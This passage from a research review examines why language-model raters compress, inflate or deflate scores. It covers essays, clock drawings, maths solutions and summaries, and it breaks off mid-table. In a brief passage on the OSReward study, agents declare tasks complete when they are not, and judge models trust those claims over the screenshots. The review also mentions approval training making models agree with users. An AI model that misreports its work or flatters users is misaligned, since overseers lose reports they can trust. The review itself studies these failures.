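Even when the prompt set a target standard deviation of 1.5, GPT-4's grades reached only 0.81. The target was hard to follow because GPT-4 graded one essay at a time, and a standard deviation describes the whole set. The spread was about a third larger than with the basic prompt. But when the teachers' grade rose by one point, GPT-4's rose on average by 0.13 points with the basic prompt and 0.14 with the full one, so almost all the added spread was unrelated to the teachers' grades.

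With the two graded essays, the Pearson correlation was higher, at 0.43, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.10, compared with 0.32 for the basic prompt. A few essays with unusual grades may have produced the higher Pearson correlation. Neither difference is reliable, because there were only 60 essays, with one human grade for each.

Lundgren describes the result as a bias towards the middle. GPT-4's average grades were above the scale's midpoint of 4, but only the average from the basic prompt differed significantly from the teachers' average. The grades bunched around that of a typical essay, a 5 on this course. In a pilot with three papers that deserved a 4, a 5 and a 7, the basic prompt gave all of them a 6. Someone who saw only GPT-4's grades might call them high, although the best paper was graded too low.

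### Clock drawings: errors at both ends

In a medical task, newer models scored poor drawings higher than humans did and good drawings lower. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) used the clock drawing test, in which a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven as part of a check for cognitive impairment. Scores run from 0, for a drawing that nobody could recognise as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The 597 drawings included about 100 for each human score, so a good rater would have given each score about equally often.

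GPT-5 rated 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 as a 1, and 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5 as a 4. The pattern was stronger in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and it appeared again when GPT-5 scored drawings from a group of Thai patients. It persisted when the prompt included scored example drawings or left out medical terms.

Any imperfect rater would show some of this pattern, because an error on a 0 can only go up and an error on a 5 can only go down. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on human-scored drawings. GPT-5 made an error towards the middle on 34.0 per cent of the drawings, and the image model did so on 25.6 per cent. The slope of GPT-5's scores was 0.049 lower (95 per cent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). By this measure, GPT-5's scores were only slightly more compressed than the image model's.

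The two ends of the scale also need different remedies. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only two of those that deserved a 1. It could partly distinguish the two groups, so a rule that corrects its underuse of 0 might help. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved one and to 26 of those that deserved a 4. These figures suggest that it failed to distinguish 4s from 5s, which no rescaling can repair. Zhang and colleagues read them as proof that GPT-5 could give top scores but held back. However, a rater that recognised the best drawings and merely avoided high scores would still give more 5s to the best drawings than to the second-best.

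The models also differed in average severity. GPT-5 gave at least a 4 to 81 per cent of the drawings that deserved a 4 or a 5, compared with 45 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 and 28 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Two model families with the same prompt

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares open-weight models as raters of solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by language models, five of which were wrong. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models scored the solutions from 1 to 10 with the same prompt, which demanded rigour and defined the levels.

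The Qwen3 scores clustered near 10, especially those of the larger model, while the GPT-OSS scores covered much of the scale. Half of the solutions were wrong, so item quality can't explain Qwen3's high scores, though it might explain those in the multilingual study.

But the models differed much less in discrimination, which Son and colleagues measured as how often a correct solution scored higher than a wrong one to the same problem, counting ties as half.

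| Rater | Scores | Correct solution ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Across the scale | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Heavily concentrated near 10 | 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Across the scale | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | Concentrated near 10 | 65.8% |

Qwen3 had the most compressed scores but came second. Averaging helped it, because each model scored every solution 64 times, and averages can differ even when most individual scores are 10s. With one score per solution, there would be many more ties, and Qwen3 would probably do worse.

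Son and colleagues also gave the GPT-OSS models two other prompts, one with a scale of 0 to 7 and one that asked only whether the solution was correct. The rankings from the three prompts had pairwise Spearman correlations of at least 0.91. For these two models, changing the prompt affected the level of the scores far more than the order of the solutions, which is a reason to expect little from telling a model to be strict.

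### Severe scores for Brazilian essays

Sunkavalli's audit found that most models scored essays more severely than humans did. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any scores. Eleven of the 12 models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, more severely than the human markers had, by 23 to 189 points on a scale of 0 to 1000. Only Llama 3.3 70B was lenient, by 30 points. On the four sets of English essays, all 11 models still available were more severe than the trained human raters, in one case by 42 per cent of the score range.

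The 12 models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. These errors combine two faults, overall severity and compression of the scale. Across all the essays, the models scored about 88 points too low on average. Without that shift, the weakest fifth would be about 150 points too high and the strongest about 128 too low. Random errors in the human scores can't explain the overall severity, but they can produce part of this remaining pattern.

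Between the top and bottom fifths by human score, the models' average ratings differed by roughly 220 points, compared with about 500 for the human averages. Sunkavalli equates 133 points with 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, so one standard deviation is about 180 points. If the human scores are roughly normally distributed, the two groups' human averages are 2.8 standard deviations apart, or about 500 points. The models' averages were 62 + 216 = 278 points closer together.

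The human scores contain errors, so even an uncompressed rater would have an expected gap of only 500 points times the reliability of those scores. That reliability is unknown for the Brazilian essays, which have only one human score each. For the English essays, the correlation between two trained people's scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the set. If the Brazilian scores are about as reliable, an uncompressed rater would have a gap of 310 to 385 points, and errors in the human scores would account for 115 to 190 of the missing 278 points, or roughly 40 to 70 per cent. The errors could account for all 278 points only if the reliability were as low as 0.44.

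Bunched scores explain only part of the rest. Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance implies that a typical model's scores had a standard deviation of about 137 points, a spread ratio of 0.76. With correlations near 0.52, the slope is about 0.76 × 0.52 = 0.40, and the weak correlation lowers it more than the narrow spread does. Stretching the scores should therefore help little, and Sunkavalli's calibration test supports this. Correcting each model's average reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points, and adjusting the spread as well reduced it only to 154.

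In the two sets of English essays that showed compression even without the effect of noise, the models' scores fell relative to the human scores as quality rose, by a median of 0.72 points on a range of 5 and 3.28 points on a range of 12. In the set of long narrative essays, which showed the reverse pattern, the models' scores rose relative to the human scores by 2.04 points on a range of 25. The original plan included the test for severity but not this analysis.

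### How accurate "uniformly high" is

GPT-4 often rates too high. It was lenient with critiques and with the coherence of summaries, and it gave top marks to most of the multilingual texts. But when it was given grading criteria, its average grade for the Swedish essays was close to the teachers', and in joint scoring it was too severe about the consistency of summaries. There is less evidence that its ratings are too uniform, because many of the items in these studies were good and deserved similar scores. The strongest evidence comes from the essay grades, whose standard deviation was about a third to a half of the teachers', though their low correlation with the teachers' grades was also a problem.

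Ratings from the models in use in 2026 don't generally bunch near the top. Those from the two Qwen3 models do, as did those from many raters in 2025 that often gave more than 8 out of 10 and produced frequent ties. But most of the models that scored the Brazilian essays were severe, and so were the five raters that Rao and Callison-Burch tested on learners' essays. Newer versions are not consistently stricter. In Sunkavalli's five comparisons, the newer model was more severe in three and more lenient in two. None of those models came from OpenAI, so the comparisons don't show how GPT-4's successors differ from it.

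GPT-4 and later models more often overrate weak items and underrate strong ones than give high scores across the board, though this pattern isn't universal. A user who sees it should first compare the model's average score with the human average, because telling a model to be strict when it already scores too low would move its scores even further from the human ones.

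## Why the scores bunch together

A single mechanism probably does not explain why language models rate too high on some tasks and too low on others. Six explanations have been proposed, and a seventh follows from statistical theory. The differences matter because rationales or anchor examples could remove some of these causes but would not affect others.

### Rating each item alone

A rater that sees one essay at a time has nothing to compare it with, so a competent essay looks good, and a 7 out of 10 has no fixed meaning unless the prompt defines it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* attributes the high, closely spaced scores it reports to this, saying that most responses "seem strong in isolation", but does not test the explanation.

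Landesberg had GPT-5 compare the two responses in each of 7,000 pairs and also score every response separately from 0 to 100. The separate scores tied in 59.8 per cent of the pairs and the direct comparisons in 3.9 per cent. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied even though the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 saw both responses in these pairs, it nearly always chose one, with an accuracy of 78.5 per cent. Accuracy was 66.3 per cent where the reference scores were close and 94.1 per cent where they were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its separate scores did not show.

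Landesberg mainly blames coarse scores, since GPT-5 used so few of the available numbers. If rounding were the whole problem, scores computed from the model's token probabilities should recover most of the loss. In *Reference-Free Rating*, such scores raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points over printed scores. In Landesberg's pairs, comparing the two responses directly raised accuracy by 20 points, from 60.5 to 80.6 per cent, counting ties as half. The models and data differ, so this is only weak evidence that seeing a second response adds information.

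Comparing papers with each other does not always order them better than scoring them one by one. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), comparison gave better results, but the advantage disappeared after recalibration. Separate scoring had ordered the papers about equally well, but its scores were in the wrong place on the scale.

Direct comparisons can also show a bias that does not appear in the scores. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that rate recorded speech. One gave about 85 per cent of recordings the same score with and without added silence, but in direct comparisons it chose the padded version only 6.9 per cent of the time. Another gave louder and quieter versions identical scores but chose the louder one in 59.1 per cent of comparisons, although loudness is hardly a sign of quality.

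If scores bunch because GPT-4 rates each item on its own, anchor examples should help, since they give it some other items to compare against. A rationale doesn't provide that comparison because it only adds more text about the same item.

### Favourite numbers

Language models produce some numbers far more often than others, even when they have nothing to rate. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 10, and it chose 7 in 97 per cent of cases. When the range was 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 per cent of cases. When they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52 per cent. The peaks at 90 and 95 in the ratings of news summaries may have a similar cause.

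Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such preferences in actual ratings. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families scored the coherence of summaries on four five-level scales: 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. The two smaller Qwen models favoured 2 both on the 0 to 4 scale, where it is the middle score, and on the 2 to 6 scale, where it is the lowest. Neither leniency nor central tendency can explain both results. The choice of scale, which should make no difference, also affected agreement with human scores: the largest Qwen model's Spearman correlation with them was 0.468 on the 1 to 5 scale and 0.313 on the 2 to 6 scale.

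Fujinuma then removed part of the preference with contrastive decoding, which combines the probabilities of a large and a small model from the same family:

adjusted value of score s = log p_large(s) − λ × log p_small(s)

The software picks the score with the highest adjusted value, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The small model is biased toward similar numbers but rates badly, so the subtraction removes more of the bias than of the judgement. For the largest Qwen model, the average correlation over the four scales rose from 0.392 to 0.438. For the largest Llama model, it rose from 0.344 to 0.375, although it fell slightly on the scale from 3 to 7.

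Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured the preference for certain numbers by giving five models the rating instructions but asking for a random number instead of a rating. They later lowered the probabilities of the numbers that had come up too often. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.344 to 0.380 for the coherence of summaries and from 0.619 to 0.715 for the similarity of sentences, but hardly changed for the helpfulness of chatbot replies (0.130 to 0.138). The correction mainly helps raters with a very strong preference. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from one Llama model, which improved from 0.075 to 0.470, while Qwen and Mistral gained less than 0.01.

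A bias towards one number can compress scores. Suppose a model can give a 6, 7 or 8. Based on the essays alone, it would give these scores probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a weaker essay and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for a stronger one. If a bias towards 8 multiplies that score's weight by five, the probabilities become 0.28, 0.17 and 0.56 for the weaker essay and 0.03, 0.09 and 0.88 for the stronger one. If the model prints its most likely score, it now gives both essays an 8. The expected scores are still in the right order, but the gap between them has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.6.

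A rationale may change the evidence for each score, but it does not remove GPT-4's tendency to overuse certain numbers. Anchor examples also contain scores, and an anchoring effect might lead the model to overuse those instead.

### Training for approval

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions. They usually train it first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on people's preferences between answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). People tend to like agreeable answers, so preference training might teach a model to praise what it rates. It might also concentrate the model's probabilities on a single answer.

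OpenAI reported a sign of the second effect when it released GPT-4 in 2023. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80 per cent probability are right 80 per cent of the time. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but later training made its calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, even when accuracy improves. OpenAI's result concerns exam questions with one right answer, so it is only indirect evidence about ratings.

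Researchers disagree about which stage of training is responsible. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a Mistral model was fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning but badly calibrated after DPO. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence after instruction tuning regardless of the training data. Jang and colleagues asked models to produce answers in stated proportions, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and measured the distance between the requested and actual proportions on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a final round of reinforcement learning. The distance also rose, from 0.20 to 0.45, in a Mistral model that reportedly had no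 RLHF. Training on human approval may therefore add to the narrowing but isn't necessary for it.

Sharper probabilities do not compress scores by themselves. The two essays from the earlier calculation show why. Suppose that training has the effect of cubing each probability and then rescaling the three to add up to 1.

| | Expected score, weaker essay | Expected score, stronger essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
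| Evidence alone | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| With a preference for 8 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| Sharpened, no preference | 6.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Sharpened, with a preference for 8 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 0.2 |

Without a favourite number, sharpening doubles the gap, because it pushes the two essays towards different scores. With one, it pushes both towards 8.

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on ratings directly in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*. They had four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters score translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9, both as base models and after tuning. The tuned models' scores clustered around 8 in much of the data, even where the human scores were distributed very differently. They measured this with kurtosis, which is high when most scores form a sharp peak and a few lie far away. For English-to-German translations,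 Gemma's kurtosis rose from 0.27 before tuning to 128 after it, while the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48.

Kurtosis rose with tuning in all 12 combinations of model and dataset for grammar corrections, but in only 15 of 28 for translations. The tuned models' ratings also correlated better with human scores than the base models' did in 32 of the 40 combinations, so some of the base models' wider spread was probably random.

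*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) has the same problem. A base model with 8 billion parameters gave only 0s and 10s, while its tuned version gave the same score in 67 to 95 per cent of calls. A larger base model spread its scores, but on all three tasks it failed a basic check of its judgements that the tuned version passed. Comparing base and tuned models in this way mixes the effect of tuning on the scores with its effect on the ability to follow a rubric at all.

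The evidence that approval training makes raters generous is weaker. *Judging the Judges* (2024) modeled a rater as judging an answer accurately with some probability and otherwise marking it correct at a fixed rate. That rate was 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, but only 0.19 for JudgeLM, a model built for judging. The study did not compare the same models before and after approval training. RLHF can make a model agree with its user's beliefs, but a rating prompt usually doesn't include the user's beliefs about the item. Most of the models in Sunkavalli's audit scored essays too severely, despite similar training.

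If a model tends to praise, requiring its rationale to list faults before the score could counteract that tendency, while a rationale without that requirement could give the model more room to praise. Reasoning also doesn't reliably improve the calibration of a model's probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately but badly calibrated when they reasoned first.

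### Scores that follow earlier scores

When a model writes several scores in one output, each score becomes part of the text on which the next one depends. An 8 for coherence can make an 8 for consistency more likely. This is the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to Thorndike's 1920 work. It could explain the correlation of 0.979 between two of GPT-4's scores for summaries. Halo makes the scores for a single essay similar, but does not by itself make different essays score alike. If the first score is compressed across essays, though, the scores that follow it will be too.

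In Sunkavalli's audit, scoring each dimension in a separate call halved halo. This supports the mechanism, because the model sees no earlier scores in a separate call. The remaining halo must have a different source, perhaps an overall impression that forms anew in every call. Human raters also show halo. Sunkavalli's planned comparison put the models' halo at or above the range for trained human raters, but a further check that used the same scoring scheme for both found no credible excess.

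It can be hard to tell whether a rater is judging a specific dimension or repeating its overall impression. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), GPT-4.1 rated texts by language learners. Its overall score correlated more strongly with human complexity scores (0.927) than its own complexity score did (0.848). A rater can therefore correlate well with human scores on every dimension by reporting the same impression each time.

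Two other studies found little sign of the problem. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a model scored 2,000 pieces of feedback, and its scores on most dimensions were almost uncorrelated with each other, while human reviewers' scores for 200 pieces were correlated. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated their own performance on seven dimensions and gave much the same ratings whether they rated all seven together or one at a time.

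Scoring each dimension in a separate call addresses this cause directly. A single rationale covering all the dimensions might make the problem worse, since every score would then depend on the same text. Anchor examples could help if some were strong on one dimension and weak on another.

### Faults the rater misses

A rater can't lower a score for a fault it doesn't notice. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often raters miss faults. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs from high-school assignments, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had checked all the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours for five of the six.

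Most of the raters recognised over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5 per cent) but the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8 per cent). Missing invalid feedback has little effect on overall accuracy, because only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid. A rater that recognises 96 per cent of the valid feedback and 25 per cent of the invalid feedback is right 90.7 per cent of the time, less often than one that accepts everything (92.5 per cent).

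Missed faults compress the scores. Suppose such a rater gives an 8 to everything it accepts and a 3 to everything it rejects. Valid items then average 7.8 and invalid ones 6.75, so a difference that should be 5 points is only about 1. Stretching the scores won't fix this, because an item with a missed fault gets the same 8 as a good one. A panel of raters would only partly help, because all 14 models missed the same 26 per cent of the invalid feedback.

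Raters are lenient even when faults are common. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 27 models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Although 57 per cent of the 1,019 runs were failures, the models accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent had declared the task complete. They relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. On 284 particularly hard runs, the best model was right less than 70 per cent of the time and the average model 52 per cent.

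Jain and colleagues' prompt required a written analysis before each verdict and included a worked example, in which the feedback was valid. Neither prevented the misses. They may have reduced the number of misses, but there was no version of the prompt without them for comparison. A rationale should help when it forces a check that the rater would otherwise skip, and an anchor example should help when it contains the kind of fault the rater needs to catch.

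A rationale also helps diagnose why a score is too high. If it mentions a serious fault, GPT-4 detected the fault but still scored too high. If it doesn't mention the fault, GPT-4 probably missed it.

### Items that really are alike

Some bunching reflects real similarity between responses. In Landesberg's data, 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts and 19 per cent between responses to the same prompt, so the responses that GPT-5 had to tell apart were much more alike than responses across the whole dataset. This similarity explains only some of GPT-5's ties, because the reference scores tied far less often.

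Raters can also be inconsistent when they compare similar items directly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average difference between two responses' scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. When the same models had to choose between the responses, they often picked a different winner when they repeated the comparison. Unstable choices can mean that the items are equally good or that the rater can't tell them apart, and only checking against an outside reference can show which is true.

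Neither remedy should widen the scores of items that are equally good. Any extra spread would be error.

### Caution under uncertainty

The last explanation requires no fault in the rater at all. Let q be an item's true quality and x everything the rater can learn about it. If the rater reports the score a, its expected squared error is

E[(q − a)² | x] = Var(q | x) + (E[q | x] − a)²

The rater can change only the second term, which is zero when a = E[q | x]. The best score is therefore the average quality of all items that would look the same to the rater. A standard result, the law of total variance, gives the spread of these scores:

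Var(E[q | x]) = Var(q) − E[Var(q | x)]

The variance of the scores is lower than the variance of true quality by exactly the rater's average remaining uncertainty. The scores vary as much as true quality if the rater is perfectly informed, and are all the same if it learns nothing about the items.

For a numerical case, suppose that true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a variance of 4, and that the rater's impression equals true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, also with a variance of 4. The best score is then

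a = 6 + [4 / (4 + 4)] × (x − 6) = 6 + 0.5 × (x − 6)

An essay that looks like a 10 gets an 8, and one that looks like a 2 gets a 4. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 2. Reporting raw impressions would use more of the scale but raise the average squared error from 2 to 4.

If all items are equally hard to judge, this compression doesn't change their order, because a better impression always leads to a higher score. The order can change when some items are harder to judge than others. If an essay looks like a 10 but the error variance is 12, its best score is 7, while an essay that looks like a 9 with an error variance of 1 gets an 8.4. The second essay now ranks higher, and this order is a better guess than the one based on first impressions.

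The scores bunch around the average that the rater assumes. If it wrongly assumes that the average essay deserves an 8, the formula becomes 8 + 0.5 × (x − 8). A weak essay that deserves a 3 then gets 5.5 on average, which is far too high, and a strong one that deserves a 9 gets 8.5, which is slightly too low.

The derivation also implies that, for a rater of this kind, the spread ratio equals the Pearson correlation with true quality. The equality still holds when human scores with independent errors replace true quality, because the errors reduce both numbers by the same factor. A spread ratio well below the correlation therefore means the scores are more compressed than uncertainty justifies. Rater B in the invented example had a spread ratio of 0.34 and a correlation of 0.94, which is why stretching its scores worked.

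In three studies, real raters' scores were narrower than the reference scores but still too wide for their accuracy. GPT-4's grades for the Swedish essays had a spread ratio of 0.42 and a correlation of 0.30 with the basic prompt. For a typical model in Sunkavalli's audit, the figures were 0.76 and about 0.52. For GPT-5's scores within each of Landesberg's prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and the slope of 0.18 implies a spread ratio of 0.67. Stretching any of these sets of scores would increase the squared error, and the raters needed better information about the items.

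The idea that language models rate this way is conjecture. At temperature 0, a model outputs its most probable score, which may not be its best estimate of quality. The expected score would be the best estimate if the model's probabilities were well calibrated, but tuning often makes them less calibrated.

Under this explanation, a rationale helps only if it brings out new evidence. If the rationale cut the error variance in the numerical example from 4 to 1, the standard deviation of the scores would rise from 1.41 to 1.79 and their correlation with true quality from 0.71 to 0.89. Anchor examples would mainly correct the rater's assumptions about how good the items are and how much their quality varies.

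### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can affect the same set of ratings. The remedies in the table are based on these causes, and most still need testing on the task at hand.

| Cause | Shown or conjecture | Sign in the data | Remedy that could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each item alone | Shown that comparison can reveal hidden differences; conjecture that isolation raises scores | Separate scores tie, but direct comparisons agree with human scores | Anchor examples |
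| Favourite numbers | Shown in several open-weight models | The same number dominates when the scale shifts | Correcting the score probabilities |
| Training for approval | Shown that tuning often makes scores more peaked; conjecture that approval training makes them generous | Rationales name serious faults, but scores stay high | A rationale that must list faults; low anchor examples |
| Earlier scores | Shown on some tasks, absent on others | Dimensions correlate less when scored in separate calls | Separate calls |
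| Missed faults | Shown | Rationales do not mention faults that people find | A rationale with specific checks; anchor examples with similar faults |
| Items that are alike | Shown for some datasets | Reliable human scores bunch too | None needed |
| Caution under uncertainty | Proved for an ideal rater; conjecture for language models | Spread ratio close to the correlation | A rationale that brings out new evidence |

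## Asking for a written rationale

Asking for a rationale is easier to try than adding anchor examples, the other common remedy, because it takes a few more lines in the prompt and no sample items. The prompt can request the rationale before or after the score, in free form or following a list of criteria, on one dimension or all of them, and with or without quotations from the item.

### The order of rationale and score

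A language model writes from left to right, so a rationale that comes after the score can't change it, and software can stop the model as soon as it gives the score. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used this to save money on hundreds of thousands of ratings by the open-weight model OLMo2-32B. Putting the score first reduced each rating from about 150 tokens to 10, and the ratings agreed more with human annotations than when the explanation came first.

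If the rationale comes first, the probability of a score s for an item x is

p(s | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(s | x, r)

where the sum runs over every rationale r that the model might write. A single run uses only one of them. If it mentions a contradiction in the essay, low scores become more likely, and if it opens with praise, high scores do. The influence can therefore be harmful as well as helpful.

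Asking the model to explain its score afterward can still affect the score, because the request is in the prompt when the model writes the number. The explanation can't affect the score because the model writes it later.

### Criteria, dimensions and quotations

In a free rationale, a model can write about whatever is easiest to describe. A list of criteria forces it to cover particular points, which helps only if they are the right ones. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found a published prompt for rating fluency from 1 to 3, with criteria quite unlike those the human raters had used on their 1-to-5 scale. The mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with the human scores when the model analysed the text before scoring it. Chiang and Lee think the analysis made the model follow the wrong criteria more closely.

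A single rationale for all dimensions uses fewer tokens than separate ones but could increase the halo effect. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) had models assess graduate-level English writing on nine criteria, and the models tended to agree more with human assessors when assessing each criterion separately. That is consistent with a halo effect, although higher agreement can have other causes.

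Quotations make a rationale easier to check. A short program can test whether each quoted passage occurs in the item, and a reader can find it quickly. A person, or at least another model, still has to decide whether the passage supports the criticism.

### A prompt and two answers

The following prompt asks for a rationale before the score, for one dimension, with quotations:

> Rate the essay's coherence from 1 to 10. An essay is coherent if each paragraph follows from the last and all of them support one argument. First quote up to three passages where coherence breaks down and explain each problem. If there are none, write "none found". Then quote one passage that connects ideas well. Say which of these points matters most for the score. On the last line, write only the score.

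The prompt includes the option to write "none found" because GPT-4, if required to list faults, will probably list some even for an essay that has none. The scores for good essays would then fall along with the others.

Suppose the essay argues that schools should start later. A useful answer might be:

> The second paragraph says that later buses "will need extra drivers", but the fourth says the change "costs nothing". The essay never resolves this. The third paragraph is about homework and has no link to starting times. The opening, "Tired pupils learn less, and the timetable makes them tired", connects two ideas well. The contradiction matters most, because the conclusion relies on the change being free.
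>
> 5

An empty answer to a looser prompt might be:

> The essay is well organised and presents its ideas clearly. Some transitions could be smoother and a few points need more development, but overall it is a coherent piece of writing.
>
> 8

An empty rationale would fit almost any essay, so it gives the model no reason to score one essay differently from another. A user can test for this by shuffling the rationales for ten essays and asking a colleague to match each one to its essay. If the colleague can't, the rationales contain little that is specific to each essay.

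The main argument for rationales is that they make the model look for faults before it picks a score. Raters miss many faults, as the tests with feedback on Python programs showed. The other argument is that people can check the reasons. A reader who sees the 5 can look up the passage about drivers and disagree, but can't do this for an 8 given without a rationale. Even if both arguments are right, rationales may not widen the range of scores.

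### Tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In the best-known early test, Chiang and Lee used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 to rate the SummEval summaries, averaging 20 scores for each summary and dimension. They used four prompts, telling the model to give only a score, to say in any form how good the summary was on a given scale, to give a score followed by an explanation, or to give an analysis followed by a score. The table gives Kendall's correlation with the human scores.

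| Instruction | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.248 | 0.185 | 0.177 | 0.248 | 0.21 |
| Open form | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.273 | 0.228 | 0.29 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.440 | 0.337 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.36 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.476 | 0.340 | 0.302 | 0.305 | 0.36 |

Asking for either kind of rationale worked much better than asking for the score alone, and the two kinds did equally well on average. An explanation written after the score can't have improved it, so in that case the improvement must have come from the prompt. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its score tends to give one that is easy to explain, and that such scores are closer to human ones. The wording probably mattered too, because switching from the score-only prompt to the open form produced about half of the gain, even though ChatGPT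 mostly wrote just a number with both. The results therefore support asking for reasons, but they are poor evidence that writing them out improves the score.

Rationales also made the results less sensitive to other settings. Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.3. The Pearson correlation for coherence fell from 0.635 to 0.589 when the model wrote an analysis before its score, and from 0.450 to 0.356 when the prompt listed evaluation steps and asked only for a score.

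*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) found that GPT-4's scores could change depending on whether it gave the score or its reasons first. The study collected 25 sets of dialogues written by a language model, all with faults such as repetition or contradiction, and had GPT models score the faults from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average of 3.26 when it scored first and 5.34 when it gave its reasons first. In the November version, the order made almost no difference (7.69 and 7.54).

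For the June version, asking for reasons after the score barely moved the average from the 3.13 given with no reasons, so the written reasons themselves seem to have had an effect. The scores mainly became harsher rather than more spread out, since the standard deviation rose only from 1.11 to 1.22. The differences between the orders were smaller when the prompt left out a few special rules, including one telling the models to prioritize the number of issues. Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ones, so it is unclear whether the harsher scores were better.

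*Automated Evaluation of Written Discourse Coherence Using GPT-4* (Naismith, Mulcaire and Burstein, 2023) compared GPT-4's ratings with expert ratings of 500 short texts from the Duolingo English Test. The experts had rated coherence on six levels, with a 0 for blank or bad-faith answers. GPT-4's agreement with them, in quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.82 when it gave a rationale before the rating, 0.81 when it gave one after, and 0.78 when it gave none. These differences are not statistically significant. All three prompts included six example texts with expert ratings, rationales or both, so asking for a rationale had less room to improve agreement than it would in a prompt without examples.

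The rationales did not remove central tendency. When GPT-4 gave its rating before the rationale, it gave fewer 1s, 5s and 6s than the experts, and it gave a 2 to most of the texts that deserved a 1. The spread of its ratings was still about nine tenths of the experts', so the compression was mild.

Naismith and colleagues also compared six of GPT-4's rationales with an expert's. For one unfinished text, GPT-4 and the expert both noted that the writer never developed the disadvantages and cited "Firstly" and "Secondly" as simple linking words. Other GPT-4 rationales borrowed heavily from the rubric. The phrase "not clearly presented or arranged" appears in three of the ten extracts that the study prints to show how GPT-4 used the word "ideas". The phrase may be accurate, but it is close to the empty rationale above.

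The rationales helped identify a possible cause of errors. GPT-4 mentioned spelling in 43 per cent of the rationales where its rating differed from the expert's, and in 30 per cent of those where the two agreed. Naismith and colleagues suspect that it was too sensitive to spelling mistakes, perhaps because it processes text as tokens and has trouble recognising misspelt words. A user who saw this pattern could tell the model to ignore spelling and then check whether agreement improved.

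### Rationales and clear criteria

A later test with GPT-4o helps explain why the gains vary so much. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) scored answers from BIGGEN-Bench, which covers nine kinds of task and has detailed criteria written by people. Their full prompt contained these criteria and a reference answer that deserved a 5. They compared it with prompts that left out one or both, averaging five scores for each answer. The table gives the correlation with human scores.

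| Prompt includes | Score only | Feedback, then score |
|---|---|---|
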